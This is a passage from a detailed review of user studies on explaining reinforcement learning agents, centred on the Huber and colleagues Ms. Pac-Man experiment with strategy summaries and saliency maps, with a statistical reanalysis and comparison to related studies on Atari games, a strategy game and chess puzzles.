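The settings of each method also made a large difference, and Huber and colleagues tested 4,918 combinations. Researchers often adjust such settings until the maps look reasonable, which can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent's reasoning. To save time, Huber and colleagues tuned the methods on ten Ms. Pac-Man states. The best set of ten came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Ranking 28 versions of occlusion on those ten states gave almost the same order as ranking them on the full 1,000, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. But this worked only when the chosen states had to be very different from one another. With a looser requirement, the important states represented the game less well than random states did.

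The benchmark did not include LRP-argmax. When Huber and colleagues used it in the 2021 study, they had run the sanity checks on it but no test of this kind. A user study can't replace such a test, because it may measure only how convincing the maps look.

### From separate maps to a video

Huber chose LRP-argmax for the videos because it marks only the most important areas, which helps when each frame passes quickly, and because it preserves the size of the Q-value. Viewers could in principle infer from a bright map that the agent expects a large reward.

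The videos don't show this information about size because Huber and colleagues rescaled the maps for each state before adding them, setting the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. A state with a Q-value of 5 could so look as bright as one with a Q-value of 50. The rescaling preserved differences only among the four frames of the same state.

LRP-argmax produces four maps for each decision, one for each input frame. The agent decides only after the fourth frame, so Huber and colleagues showed only the fourth map, on that frame. On the three frames before it, they blended the previous map into the new one because pilot participants had complained about flickering.

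The blending makes the video easier to watch, but the map on screen no longer corresponds exactly to the current action. If the blend advances in equal steps, the first frame after a decision shows three-quarters of the old map and one-quarter of the next one. The next decision's map therefore starts to appear before the agent has made that decision, while Ms. Pac-Man is still carrying out the previous one. Each map appears unblended for only one frame. The viewer also never sees the maps of the three earlier frames, which could show where the network uses a ghost's movement.

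Some of the flickering came from the game itself, because the Atari version doesn't draw every object in every frame. Huber and colleagues combined each frame with the one before it and kept the brighter value of each pixel. This steadied the picture but created small errors, such as red pellets showing through blue ghosts.

They then added the map to the green channel of the colour image, so that relevant areas appeared green. They also blacked out part of the screen so that viewers couldn't judge an agent by its score. The article describes this part as the bottom half, which would hide much of the maze. A caption in Huber refers only to "the bottom of the screen" and mentions the score and the remaining lives, which seems more likely. If an agent relied on the score, viewers could not have learned this from the video, because the mask would have hidden either the green patch or the number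 underneath it.

The finished videos also had a black screen for one second between clips. At 30 frames per second, some simple arithmetic, based on the published settings and not on measurements of the videos, shows how little time the viewer had:

| Part of the video | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One clip | 21 states × 4 frames ÷ 30 | 2.8 seconds |
| One decision | 4 frames ÷ 30 | 0.13 seconds |
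| One unblended map | 1 frame ÷ 30 | 0.03 seconds |
| Five clips with four breaks | 5 × 2.8 + 4 | 18 seconds |

A summary therefore contains 105 decisions, and the video shows their maps at seven or eight per second. The viewer has to follow the green areas while also watching Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts and the pills. The state that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected as important appears about 1.3 seconds into its clip and stays on screen for 0.13 seconds at normal speed.

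## The Ms. Pac-Man experiment and what its numbers support

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to watch these videos and judge the agents. Everyone judged the same three agents, but some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and others saw random moments. About half of each group also saw the green saliency maps. Comparing the four groups gives separate estimates of the effects of the choice of moments and the maps.

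### Three agents and four conditions

The three DQN agents each had 5 million steps of training, but with different rewards:

- The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score, divided by ten so that a regular pill gave a reward of 1.
- The power pill agent earned a reward only for power pills. In practice, it got one whenever the score rose by 50 to 99 points in a single step, because Ms. Pac-Man always has to eat at least one regular pill just before a power pill. Eating a ghost, which is worth 200 points or more, earned it nothing.
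- The fear-ghosts agent learned from the game score too, but with a penalty of 100 each time a ghost caught it.

Nobody can read an agent's strategy directly from its network, so Huber and colleagues used these known goals as a substitute for the correct answer. They assigned each participant to one of four conditions, in which S stands for saliency maps:

| | Likelihood-based summary | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary |
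|---|---|---|
| Without maps | L (33 people) | H (33 people) |
| With maps | L+S (34 people) | H+S (33 people) |

L and L+S used the same clips, and so did H and H+S. A difference between L and L+S must therefore come from the maps, from the extra instructions that explained them, or from chance.

The random clips came in ten versions, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV seems to have produced only one summary per agent, so everyone in H and H+S watched the same fifteen clips. The significance tests account for chance differences between people but not between recordings. A new recording of the same agents might have produced clips that were either more helpful or less helpful.

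The number of participants is slightly uncertain. The 2020 preprint by Huber and colleagues reports 134, and the printed article reports 133. However, the printed article also reports 402 answers to a question that each participant answered three times, which implies 134 participants. The test results are the same in both versions.

### What participants did

The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and more than 97% of their earlier work on the platform had been approved. Colour-blind people could not take part. Everyone read the rules of the game, played it, and had to pass a quiz about it. A second quiz covered the videos and, in L+S and H+S, the saliency maps. Participants earned $4, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

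The retrospection task came first, with one summary for each agent in random order. The agent comparison task followed and covered all three pairs of agents, again in random order. In both tasks, participants rated their confidence and gave reasons for their answers.

After each task, participants rated their satisfaction with the videos on a five-point scale, including whether the videos had given them an idea of the agents' strategies and whether they contained irrelevant details. Participants in the L+S and H+S conditions also rated whether the green highlighting was useful, and Huber and colleagues included this rating in the average. Someone who liked the clips but not the highlighting would therefore have a lower average than someone who liked the clips equally and never saw a map. This makes it hard to compare satisfaction between the conditions with maps and those without.

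Some participants stopped watching the videos after the first task. To identify them, Huber and colleagues gave each person one point for every pause and for every video watched to the end, and subtracted a point for every video not started. They excluded 5 people with fewer than three points from the retrospection results, leaving 128, and 11 people with fewer than six points from the comparison results, leaving 122. The rule was lenient because a participant who skipped one of the three retrospection videos could stay in by finishing the other two and pausing each once.

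### How the answers were scored

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study began. In the object selection part of the retrospection task, participants gained a point for each object connected with the agent's goal and a point for Pac-Man, which the researchers considered every agent's source of information. They lost a point for each object unrelated to the agent's reward, and half a point for each object that brought some reward but was not the agent's focus. Selecting more than three objects gave a score of zero. For the power pill agent, a participant who selected Pac-Man and the power pill would score 2 points, and one who also selected ghosts would score 1. Each participant's final score was the total for the three agents.

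Scoring the written descriptions took more judgement. A coder from outside the team found 67 ideas in them, which Huber and colleagues combined into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts" and "eat blue ghosts". Each group that appeared in a description scored one point if it was correct for that agent, minus one if it was wrong, and zero if it was a by-product of the agent's strategy.

One participant wrote that an agent mainly avoided ghosts and ate normal pills, and did not hunt ghosts after eating a power pill. This would score zero as a description of the fear-ghosts agent, because avoiding ghosts is correct, ignoring blue ghosts is wrong, and eating normal pills is neutral. It would score −2 as a description of the regular agent, if every group that the key doesn't list as correct or neutral counts as wrong. The key lists 16 correct points across the three agents, but few people would mention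 them all in a brief answer. Only one coder classified the answers, so agreement between coders could not be measured.

### What Huber and colleagues expected

They set out four hypotheses:

1. In both tasks, people who see HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries will perform better and be more satisfied than people who see likelihood-based ones.
2. Saliency maps will improve performance and satisfaction in both tasks.
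3. In the agent comparison task, the choice of moments will matter more than the maps, because the clips directly show how the agents act.
4. In the retrospection task, the maps will matter more than the choice of moments, because they show what information the agent uses. More specifically, the maps will help people recognise Pac-Man as important, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV will help them recognise goals such as power pills and blue ghosts.

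### Results

The choice of moments made a clear difference, but the maps had no statistically significant effects. Huber and colleagues report some comparison scores as the number correct out of three and others as a proportion, so the table converts them all to percentages. The table also lists the p-values and, where reported, the effect size r.

| | Object selection (points) | Correct comparisons | Written strategy (points) | Satisfaction, retrospection (1–5) | Satisfaction, comparison (1–5) |
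|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.50 | 54% | – | 3.17 | – |
| H | 2.50 | 70% | 1.50 | 3.63 | – |
| L+S | 0.73 | 65% | – | 3.12 | – |
| H+S | 2.55 | 71% | 2.13 | 3.52 | – |
| H better than L | p = 0.008, r = 0.34 | p = 0.014, r = 0.30 | – | p = 0.021, r = 0.29 | p = 0.147 |
| H+S better than L+S | p = 0.00003, r = 0.58 | p = 0.180, r = 0.13 | – | p = 0.035, r = 0.27 | p = 0.235 |
| L+S better than L | p = 0.965 | p = 0.062, r = 0.21 | – | p = 0.677 | p = 0.627 |
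| H+S better than H | p = 0.514 | p = 0.307 | p = 0.088, r = 0.20 | p = 0.710 | p = 0.833 |

A dash means that Huber and colleagues show the mean only in a chart or do not report the test. The p-values come from Mann-Whitney tests, which compare how two groups' scores rank against each other. The effect size r is the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, an r of 0.34 means the person from the first group would score higher 67% of the time.

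In the agent comparison task, the 95% confidence interval for group L's accuracy runs from 45% to 64%. This includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the group may have learned nothing from its videos about which agent was better. Group H was right 70% of the time, which supports Amir and Amir's earlier finding and extends it to agents based on neural networks. When the videos included saliency maps, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was only 6 percentage points and not significant.

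HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had its greatest effect on object selection, where it raised the average score by 1 point without saliency maps and by 1.8 points with them. Participants in the H and H+S conditions also recognised the agents' particular goals more often, both when selecting objects and when describing the strategies. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!"

Participants who saw saliency maps were more likely to mention that an agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. But few of them seem to have relied on the maps. In the retrospection task, fewer than one in three of their justifications referred to the maps' green highlighting, and in the comparison task even fewer did. Most participants in every group based their answers on how the agents played. One commented, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another thought the green area should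 be bigger or more prominent, and a third found that the maps took some learning. A fourth was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

In the retrospection task, H, the group with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and no maps, was slightly more confident about its analyses, spent less time on them, and paused the videos less often. It gave the most answers without a real justification, an average of 0.66 out of three, compared with 0.38 for L+S, the next highest group. This difference did not recur in the comparison task, and Huber and colleagues treat it only as an observation for later research.

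Huber and colleagues also looked separately at 19 participants who reported having taken an AI course or doing research in the field. Seventeen remained in the comparison task after exclusions. Their averages were 1.6 correct choices out of three in H (8 of 15 in total), 2.25 in L+S (9 of 12) and 2.5 in H+S (10 of 12), so people with AI training seemed to do better with maps. But one different choice by any of the four people in H+S would have changed that group's average by 0.25. Huber and colleagues point out that this sample was too small and that they had not planned the analysis. It does not appear in the 2020 preprint, and nobody checked the participants' claims about their training.

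### The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect

With about 30 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the maps. A rough calculation, which is not in the article, shows how large an effect would have to be. It uses the standard approximation for comparing two means, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

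$$d = (z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{30}} \approx 0.64$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the group means in standard deviations, and $n$ is the number of people in each group. With a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.72. For a 90% chance of detection, it would be 0.84. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so an experiment of this size can reliably detect a large effect but not a medium one.

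The scores in the experiment did not follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only approximate. For normally distributed scores, the effect size in the results table would be:

$$r = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 0.64 corresponds to an r of about 0.35. The effect of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on object selection was about that size without maps and well above it with them. The two most promising effects of the maps had r values of only about 0.2. If an effect of that size is real, the experiment had about a 40% chance of detecting it, and would have needed nearly 100 people per group to raise that chance to 80%. The lack of a significant benefit is therefore weak evidence that the maps don't help.

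### The maps may have made object selection worse

L+S scored 0.73 in object selection, compared with 1.50 for L, but the p-value for this comparison is 0.965. A two-sided test would have given a much lower p-value for a difference of this size. Huber and colleagues probably used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. They do not say so, but their results table labels the comparison "L+S > L".

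The article's other figures support this inference. For H against L on object selection, the Mann-Whitney U is 346.5. If the groups had 32 and 33 people, which fits the reported effect size, the p-value is about 0.009 one-sided and 0.017 two-sided. The article gives 0.008. For H+S against L+S, U is 206.5, so the p-value is about 0.00003 one-sided and 0.00007 two-sided. The article gives 0.00003.

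If the tests were one-sided, a p-value of 0.965 for a benefit implies about 0.035 for harm, or about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The implied effect size is roughly −0.26, so the maps seem to have lowered this score by more than they raised either of the two scores that showed a promising gain. The group means and their confidence intervals give almost the same two-sided p-value.

Huber and colleagues describe the gains with p-values of 0.062 and 0.088 as marginally significant and suggest they could guide future research. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, to 0.12 and 0.18. The evidence that maps hurt object selection with likelihood-based summaries is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for either gain. However, that result is still not significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test, and nobody predicted it.

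One-sided tests also make the results for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look slightly stronger than two-sided tests would. When the p-values are doubled, the difference in object selection and the difference between H and L in agent comparison remain significant, but the p-value for satisfaction in H+S compared with L+S rises from 0.035 to 0.07.

### Whether the effect of the maps depended on the summary

For likelihood-based summaries, adding saliency maps was associated with a lower object selection score and a higher score in the agent comparison task. Both scores were almost the same with or without maps for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. Huber and colleagues wrote that the maps' positive effects in the retrospection task were visible only with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and suggested that people who saw those summaries in the comparison task may have had less reason to rely on the maps.

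To find out whether the effect of the maps really depended on the summary, one has to test the interaction: the effect of the maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV minus their effect with likelihood-based summaries. Huber and colleagues do not report such a test. The means and confidence intervals in their article allow a rough estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Object selection (points) | Correct comparisons (percentage points) |
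|---|---|---|
| Effect of maps with likelihood-based summaries | −0.77 (−1.59 to 0.05) | +11 (−3 to 25) |
| Effect of maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | +0.05 (−0.72 to 0.82) | +1 (−13 to 15) |
| Interaction | +0.82 (−0.31 to 1.95) | −10 (−30 to 10) |
| Average effect of maps | −0.36 (−0.92 to 0.20) | +6 (−4 to 16) |
| Average effect of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | +1.41 (0.85 to 1.97) | +11 (1 to 21) |

The two interactions have opposite signs and both intervals include zero, so the experiment can't show that the maps work differently with different summaries. The same calculation isn't possible for the written descriptions because the article gives the means only for H and H+S.

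The average effect of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is above zero in both tasks, and the average effect of the maps is not clearly different from zero in either. But this does not establish that the choice of moments mattered more than the maps in the agent comparison task, as Huber and colleagues conclude. If $m$ is the mean score of a group, the difference between the two average effects simplifies to a comparison of two groups:

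$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{H}-m_{L})+(m_{HS}-m_{LS})\right]-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{LS}-m_{L})+(m_{HS}-m_{H})\right]=m_{H}-m_{LS}$$

The H group chose correctly in 70% of its comparisons and the L+S group in 65%. The approximate interval for this difference runs from −8 to 18 percentage points, so the data don't show whether the choice of moments or the saliency maps mattered more. In object selection, the H group scored 1.77 points higher than the L+S group, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.59. The choice of moments clearly mattered more there, contrary to Huber and colleagues' hypothesis for the retrospection task, which they themselves reject.

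### How many tests there were

The results table contains 17 tests, and Huber and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple tests. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.003 here. Only the difference in object selection between H+S and L+S would remain significant at that threshold.

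That correction is probably too strict, because the tests overlap and some concern satisfaction instead of performance. A narrower check could include only the four tests of whether HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved performance, using Holm's method, which loosens the threshold slightly after each test that passes. All three significant results would remain significant. With two-sided p-values, the two object selection results would remain significant, but the agent comparison result would narrowly fail.

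The evidence for the maps is weaker. Nine of the tests were for a benefit from maps, and two of these had p-values below 0.1. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least two such results would still be about 23%.

### Credit for describing the map

The strongest evidence for combining the two methods comes from the written descriptions, where H+S averaged 2.13 points and H averaged 1.50. But the scoring made some of this gain likely. For all three agents, the answer key gives a point for writing that the agent focuses on Pac-Man or the area around it. The green patches in the videos are usually in that area, and participants without maps could not directly see what the agent was using.

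A participant could score 3 points, more than the H+S average, by writing "it focuses on the area around itself" about every agent, without recognising any difference between the agents' strategies. The average total score was only 0.63 points higher in H+S than in H. The maps would account for that whole gain if they led people to add this remark to an average of 0.63 more of their three descriptions. Huber and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to such remarks.

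The gain may still show that some participants read the maps as intended, and knowing what information an agent uses is part of a good mental model. But remarks about the area around Pac-Man are not evidence that participants better understood what the agent was trying to do. The key also treats this area as the agents' main source of information, which seems to be based on the maps themselves. A different answer might have scored well under a key based on the much broader z-plus maps.

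Selecting Pac-Man also earned a point in object selection, but the maps did not raise that score. Huber and colleagues suggest that the question about objects was too simple to capture what people learned from the maps, because players already know Pac-Man is important. The written answers could show how an agent used an object. This explanation may be right, but the article gives a p-value for only one of the four possible comparisons of written scores.

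### How Huber and colleagues interpret the results

Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of moments mattered more than the maps, and they call the results for the maps mixed. They see the two methods as complementary, because HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped participants understand what the agents were trying to achieve and the maps helped them understand what information the agents used. They support combining the two, partly because H+S had the highest scores. It did score highest on all three performance measures, but it led H by only 0.05 points in object selection and 1 percentage point in agent comparison. Satisfaction after the retrospection task was slightly higher in H (3.63) than in H+S (3.52).

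Huber and colleagues present the results in much the same way in their shorter 2022 version. They describe the higher written scores in H+S as a trend, but in the discussion they state without qualification that saliency maps alone improved people's ability to place appropriate trust in the agents. That claim is based on the difference between L and L+S, which had a p-value of 0.062.

Huber and colleagues acknowledge several limitations in the 2021 article. The experiment used only one game, one way of selecting moments and one kind of saliency map, although they think other maps that only highlight pixels would have similar problems. They also couldn't know how the agents really reasoned. Training the agents with different rewards gave them different goals, but an agent may not look at its goal as a person would. Since the maps didn't help participants tell the goals apart, the researchers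 suspect that the agents weren't paying direct attention to their goals. They suggest that agents that differ in some way other than their goals might give maps a fairer test.

The tasks tested how well participants recognised agents' goals and compared their abilities. Participants never had to predict an agent's next action, so the experiment does not show whether they could apply what they had learned to a new situation. Someone might correctly identify power pills as an agent's goal and still not know which way it would turn if a ghost were between it and the pill.

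No replication or reanalysis of the experiment was known as of October 2026. Scopus lists 44 works that cite the article by Huber and colleagues, and one of them could contain a reanalysis that is hard to find by searching for the article's title. The closest follow-up, by Septon and colleagues, combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with reward decomposition instead of saliency maps. Huber's 2024 dissertation includes the experiment as the first of three user studies. The other two, however, tested reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations, which show how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently.

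## What saliency maps did for users when tested without a summary

Everyone in the 2021 experiment saw a strategy summary, so the experiment could not measure what saliency maps do without one. Four other user studies come closer to doing so. They used a few hand-picked situations to test whether maps helped people predict an agent's next move, describe how it worked, judge whether its strategy was sound, or solve a chess puzzle.

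### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested their object maps on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. These maps shade each object by how much it raises or lowers the value of the agent's chosen move.

The first task tested whether people could connect a map with a situation. Participants watched a five-second clip twice, saw three still frames of object maps, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The maps did come from the clip in half of the 20 trials. In the other half, they came from a clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not rely on her position. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the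 last ten, which suggests that people need practice with such maps.

Iyer and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.81 for this task and call it good. This is the chance that a larger share of the 40 participants answered "match" in a random matching trial than in a random non-matching one. Pooling the answers this way cancels out many individual mistakes, so the 61% is a better measure of how well one viewer can do the task.

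The second task was action prediction. Everyone watched a new clip that stopped just before an important move. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object maps for the same three frames. The last frame showed the decision point, so the map group could see what was influencing the choice they had to predict. But the map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +9 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

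The maps replaced the screenshots in this test, so participants in the map group had to remember from the clip where the walls were and what each object was, while the screenshot group could still see them. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the two displays carry complementary information, but their experiment can't show what happens when people see both together, as participants did in the 2021 videos.

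The averages also hide large differences between trials. Screenshots led to better predictions in one of the ten trials and maps in two. None of these three differences would remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons, but an overall test found that the effect of the maps varied significantly by trial (p = 0.005). In one of the two trials where maps did better, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry, as a person might. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that she would go down, and their explanations mentioned the pellets marked on the map. Maps may therefore help most when the agent does something a human player would not.

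### Maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger study with 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

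Each participant worked through the same 14 decisions in one of four groups:

- The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score.
- The saliency group also saw saliency maps.
- The rewards group saw bars that split the agent's expected score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts.
- The "everything" group saw both the maps and the bars.

The saliency maps were static images, and they were more specific than a single heat map because each covered one of five properties: health, size, whether an object was a friend or an enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and whether a tank was present. To make them, the researchers changed one property at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how the agent's estimates changed. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

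After the last decision, participants described in writing how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic concepts worth 25% each, adding a little for further insights and deducting a little for errors. The table gives the results, along with a rough conversion into standard deviations that is not in the paper. The conversion uses $d \approx 2\sqrt{F/N}$, where $F$ is the test statistic and $N$ is the number of people compared, and assumes groups of about equal size.

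| Comparison | People | F | p | Approximate gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything against control | 61 | 8.37 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | 124 | 6.45 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Saliency maps against no saliency maps | 124 | 3.00 | 0.086 | 0.31 |

Anderson and colleagues report that only people given both explanations, the maps and the bars, did significantly better than the control group. The gain from both together, 0.74, is about what one would expect from adding the two separate gains, so the result doesn't show that the maps and the bars strengthened each other.

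The results also don't show that reward bars work better than maps. The two gains differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.5. The scoring may also have favoured the bars. One of the four basic concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars displayed the agent's expected score.

A gain of 0.31 would be small but useful. If the true gain is that size, this experiment had only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

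### What people learned from each kind of explanation

Anderson and colleagues sorted the ideas in the descriptions into 18 categories and discuss four in which the groups differed in an interesting way:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | Of these, how many saw the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| The agent considers future rewards | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
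| The agent is too worried about future penalties | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
| The agent behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

The third idea identifies a flaw in the agent. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its own allies. It learned to expect such accidents, and its estimates still included heavy penalties for them after training, when it no longer made random moves. The bars showed these exaggerated penalties, which nobody could have seen by watching the trained agent, since it attacked an ally only when it had no alternative.

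The idea credited to the maps is about the agent's habit of going on suicide missions when its health was low. A map that marked the agent's health as important could have helped people notice this. But about half of all participants saw maps, so if the maps had made no difference, seven or eight of the 15 people would have seen them anyway. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would happen by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence for the first and third ideas in the table is much stronger.

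### More information and slower answers

Participants also predicted which object the agent would attack at each of the 14 decisions. They made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations. This test is harder than the one Iyer and colleagues used and closer to what a viewer must do after watching a summary.

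No group improved over the session, and the best explanation depended on the situation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. At two others, where the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these wrong, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that they needed the saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At another decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, and 13 of the 19 people who predicted this had seen reward bars.

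At three decisions, the control group made the best predictions and the "everything" group, which saw both explanations, made the worst. Some participants with both explanations tried to take all the information into account, and one complained of confusion about "the main factor for movement". At one of these decisions, a control participant answered correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

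Three such decisions out of 14 are not strong evidence of overload alone. If the four groups had ranked in random order each time, the "everything" group would have come last and the control group first at three or more decisions about 10% of the time. The timing data are stronger evidence. Anderson and colleagues added the extra time people spent when they had only maps, and the extra time when they had only bars, to the control group's time. The "everything" group took longer than this total at every decision. It also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

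The amount of material helps explain this. The agent estimated six types of reward for each of four possible targets, and the researchers could compute five maps for each estimate, or 120 maps for a single decision. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, describes the mental effort of using both explanations as disproportionately high.

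These participants had eight minutes for most decisions and could study still images. The Ms. Pac-Man videos had only one map per decision, but each map appeared for a fraction of a second.

### Spotting an agent that relies on the wrong cue

Maps helped the 31 students in a 2017 study more. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) surveyed them about two agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Both agents had learned to imitate an expert program. One agent's screen had a few extra pixels at the top that revealed the expert's most likely move. The other agent saw similar pixels with random values, so it had to learn from the game itself.

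The first agent was overfit, meaning it had learned to depend on extra pixels that would not appear in a normal game. It played as well as the second agent, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two apart by watching them. The saliency maps made the difference obvious because they highlighted the extra pixels only for the overfit agent.

The students first watched plain videos of both agents, then the same videos with maps. Each time, they answered which agent had the more robust strategy:

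| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The normal agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

When asked what the overfit agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% of participants named the ball after watching the video without saliency maps, and the same percentage named the extra pixels after watching the video with them.

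On the first question, seven more students answered correctly with the saliency maps, 18 instead of 11. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and running one would require knowing how many students changed their answers in each direction. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away, the p-value would be about 0.016. If ten switched to it and three away, it would be about 0.09. The plain video also always came first, and no group watched it twice, so some students might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the saliency maps. But it is hard to see how a second plain viewing could have led two-thirds of them to identify the extra pixels.

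The maps were less helpful for the normal agent. The share of students who named the ball as the agent's main source of information fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and the bricks. A map is easier to interpret when the agent uses one suspicious cue than when it uses several sensible ones.

The researchers also used maps to investigate why some of their own agents played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents appeared to follow the corridors they had cleared and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agents were not penalized when a ghost caught them. This informal example shows how a map can help someone who knows which objects a good player should watch.

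### Hints for chess players

*Explain Your Move*, the paper that introduced SARFA, includes a test with 40 chess players of moderate to strong ability (ratings of 1600 to 2000). They solved 15 puzzles, each either without a map or with one of three kinds of saliency map. The maps explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a leading chess program, and marked the pieces that mattered to it. *Explain Your Move* gives these averages:

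| Map | Puzzles solved | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players solve more puzzles in less time. The other two kinds of map made players less accurate than they were with no map. The researchers observed that maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the winning idea.

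The paper contains no significance tests for this experiment. If the 600 answers were split evenly among the four conditions, the gain from SARFA would be about 16 percentage points, give or take 11. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same players and puzzles appear many times in the data. The text also contradicts the table by describing the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than none, although players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without maps and took longer.

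Unlike participants in the other studies, the players were trying to find the right move rather than to understand the agent, and a map of the pieces behind Stockfish's move is a strong hint. Stockfish is also not a reinforcement learning agent, since it chooses moves by searching ahead and judging positions with hand-written rules. The experiment therefore did not test how well people understand such agents, but it does show that the choice of saliency method can determine whether a map helps or harms.

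### Why some of these maps helped more

The four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Display | What the map marked | What people had to answer | Effect of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Still frames | Objects | What will the agent do next? | No clear difference from screenshots |
| Anderson and colleagues | Still images | Properties of objects | How does the agent decide? | Small gain, not significant |
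| Greydanus and colleagues | Video | Areas of the screen | Which agent is more robust? | Correct answers rose from 35.5% to 58.1% |
| *Explain Your Move* | Still positions | Pieces relevant to one move | What is the best move? | Gain with SARFA, losses with two other methods |

The choice between still images and video doesn't explain the pattern. The students Greydanus and colleagues tested benefited from maps in a video, while still images produced no clear gain in the two studies at the top of the table, though having time to study a still image may have helped the chess players use a map. Marking whole objects instead of pixels doesn't explain the pattern either. Iyer and colleagues marked objects and found no overall benefit in prediction, and in the chess test all three methods marked whole pieces.

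Using a map that is specific to the chosen action seems to matter when people have to work out what that action is. In the chess test, only SARFA was designed to leave out pieces that affected the value of the position in general or the value of other moves. The Breakout students only had to find out whether an agent was using the extra pixels at all, so a map that responded to any change in the agent's output was good enough.

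In the two clearest successes, knowing where something was on the screen or the board largely answered the question. The Breakout students could spot the overfit agent once they knew which parts of the screen it attended to, and the chess players could find the move more easily once they knew which pieces were involved. To predict a move in Ms. Pac-Man, users must know which objects matter and also work out what the agent will do about them. Participants in the 2021 experiment had to make a similar inference to identify an agent's goal or decide which of two agents played better, and their maps barely distinguished between actions. This explanation is tentative because the studies are few and differ in many ways, but research on image classifiers is consistent with it.

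### Evidence from image classification

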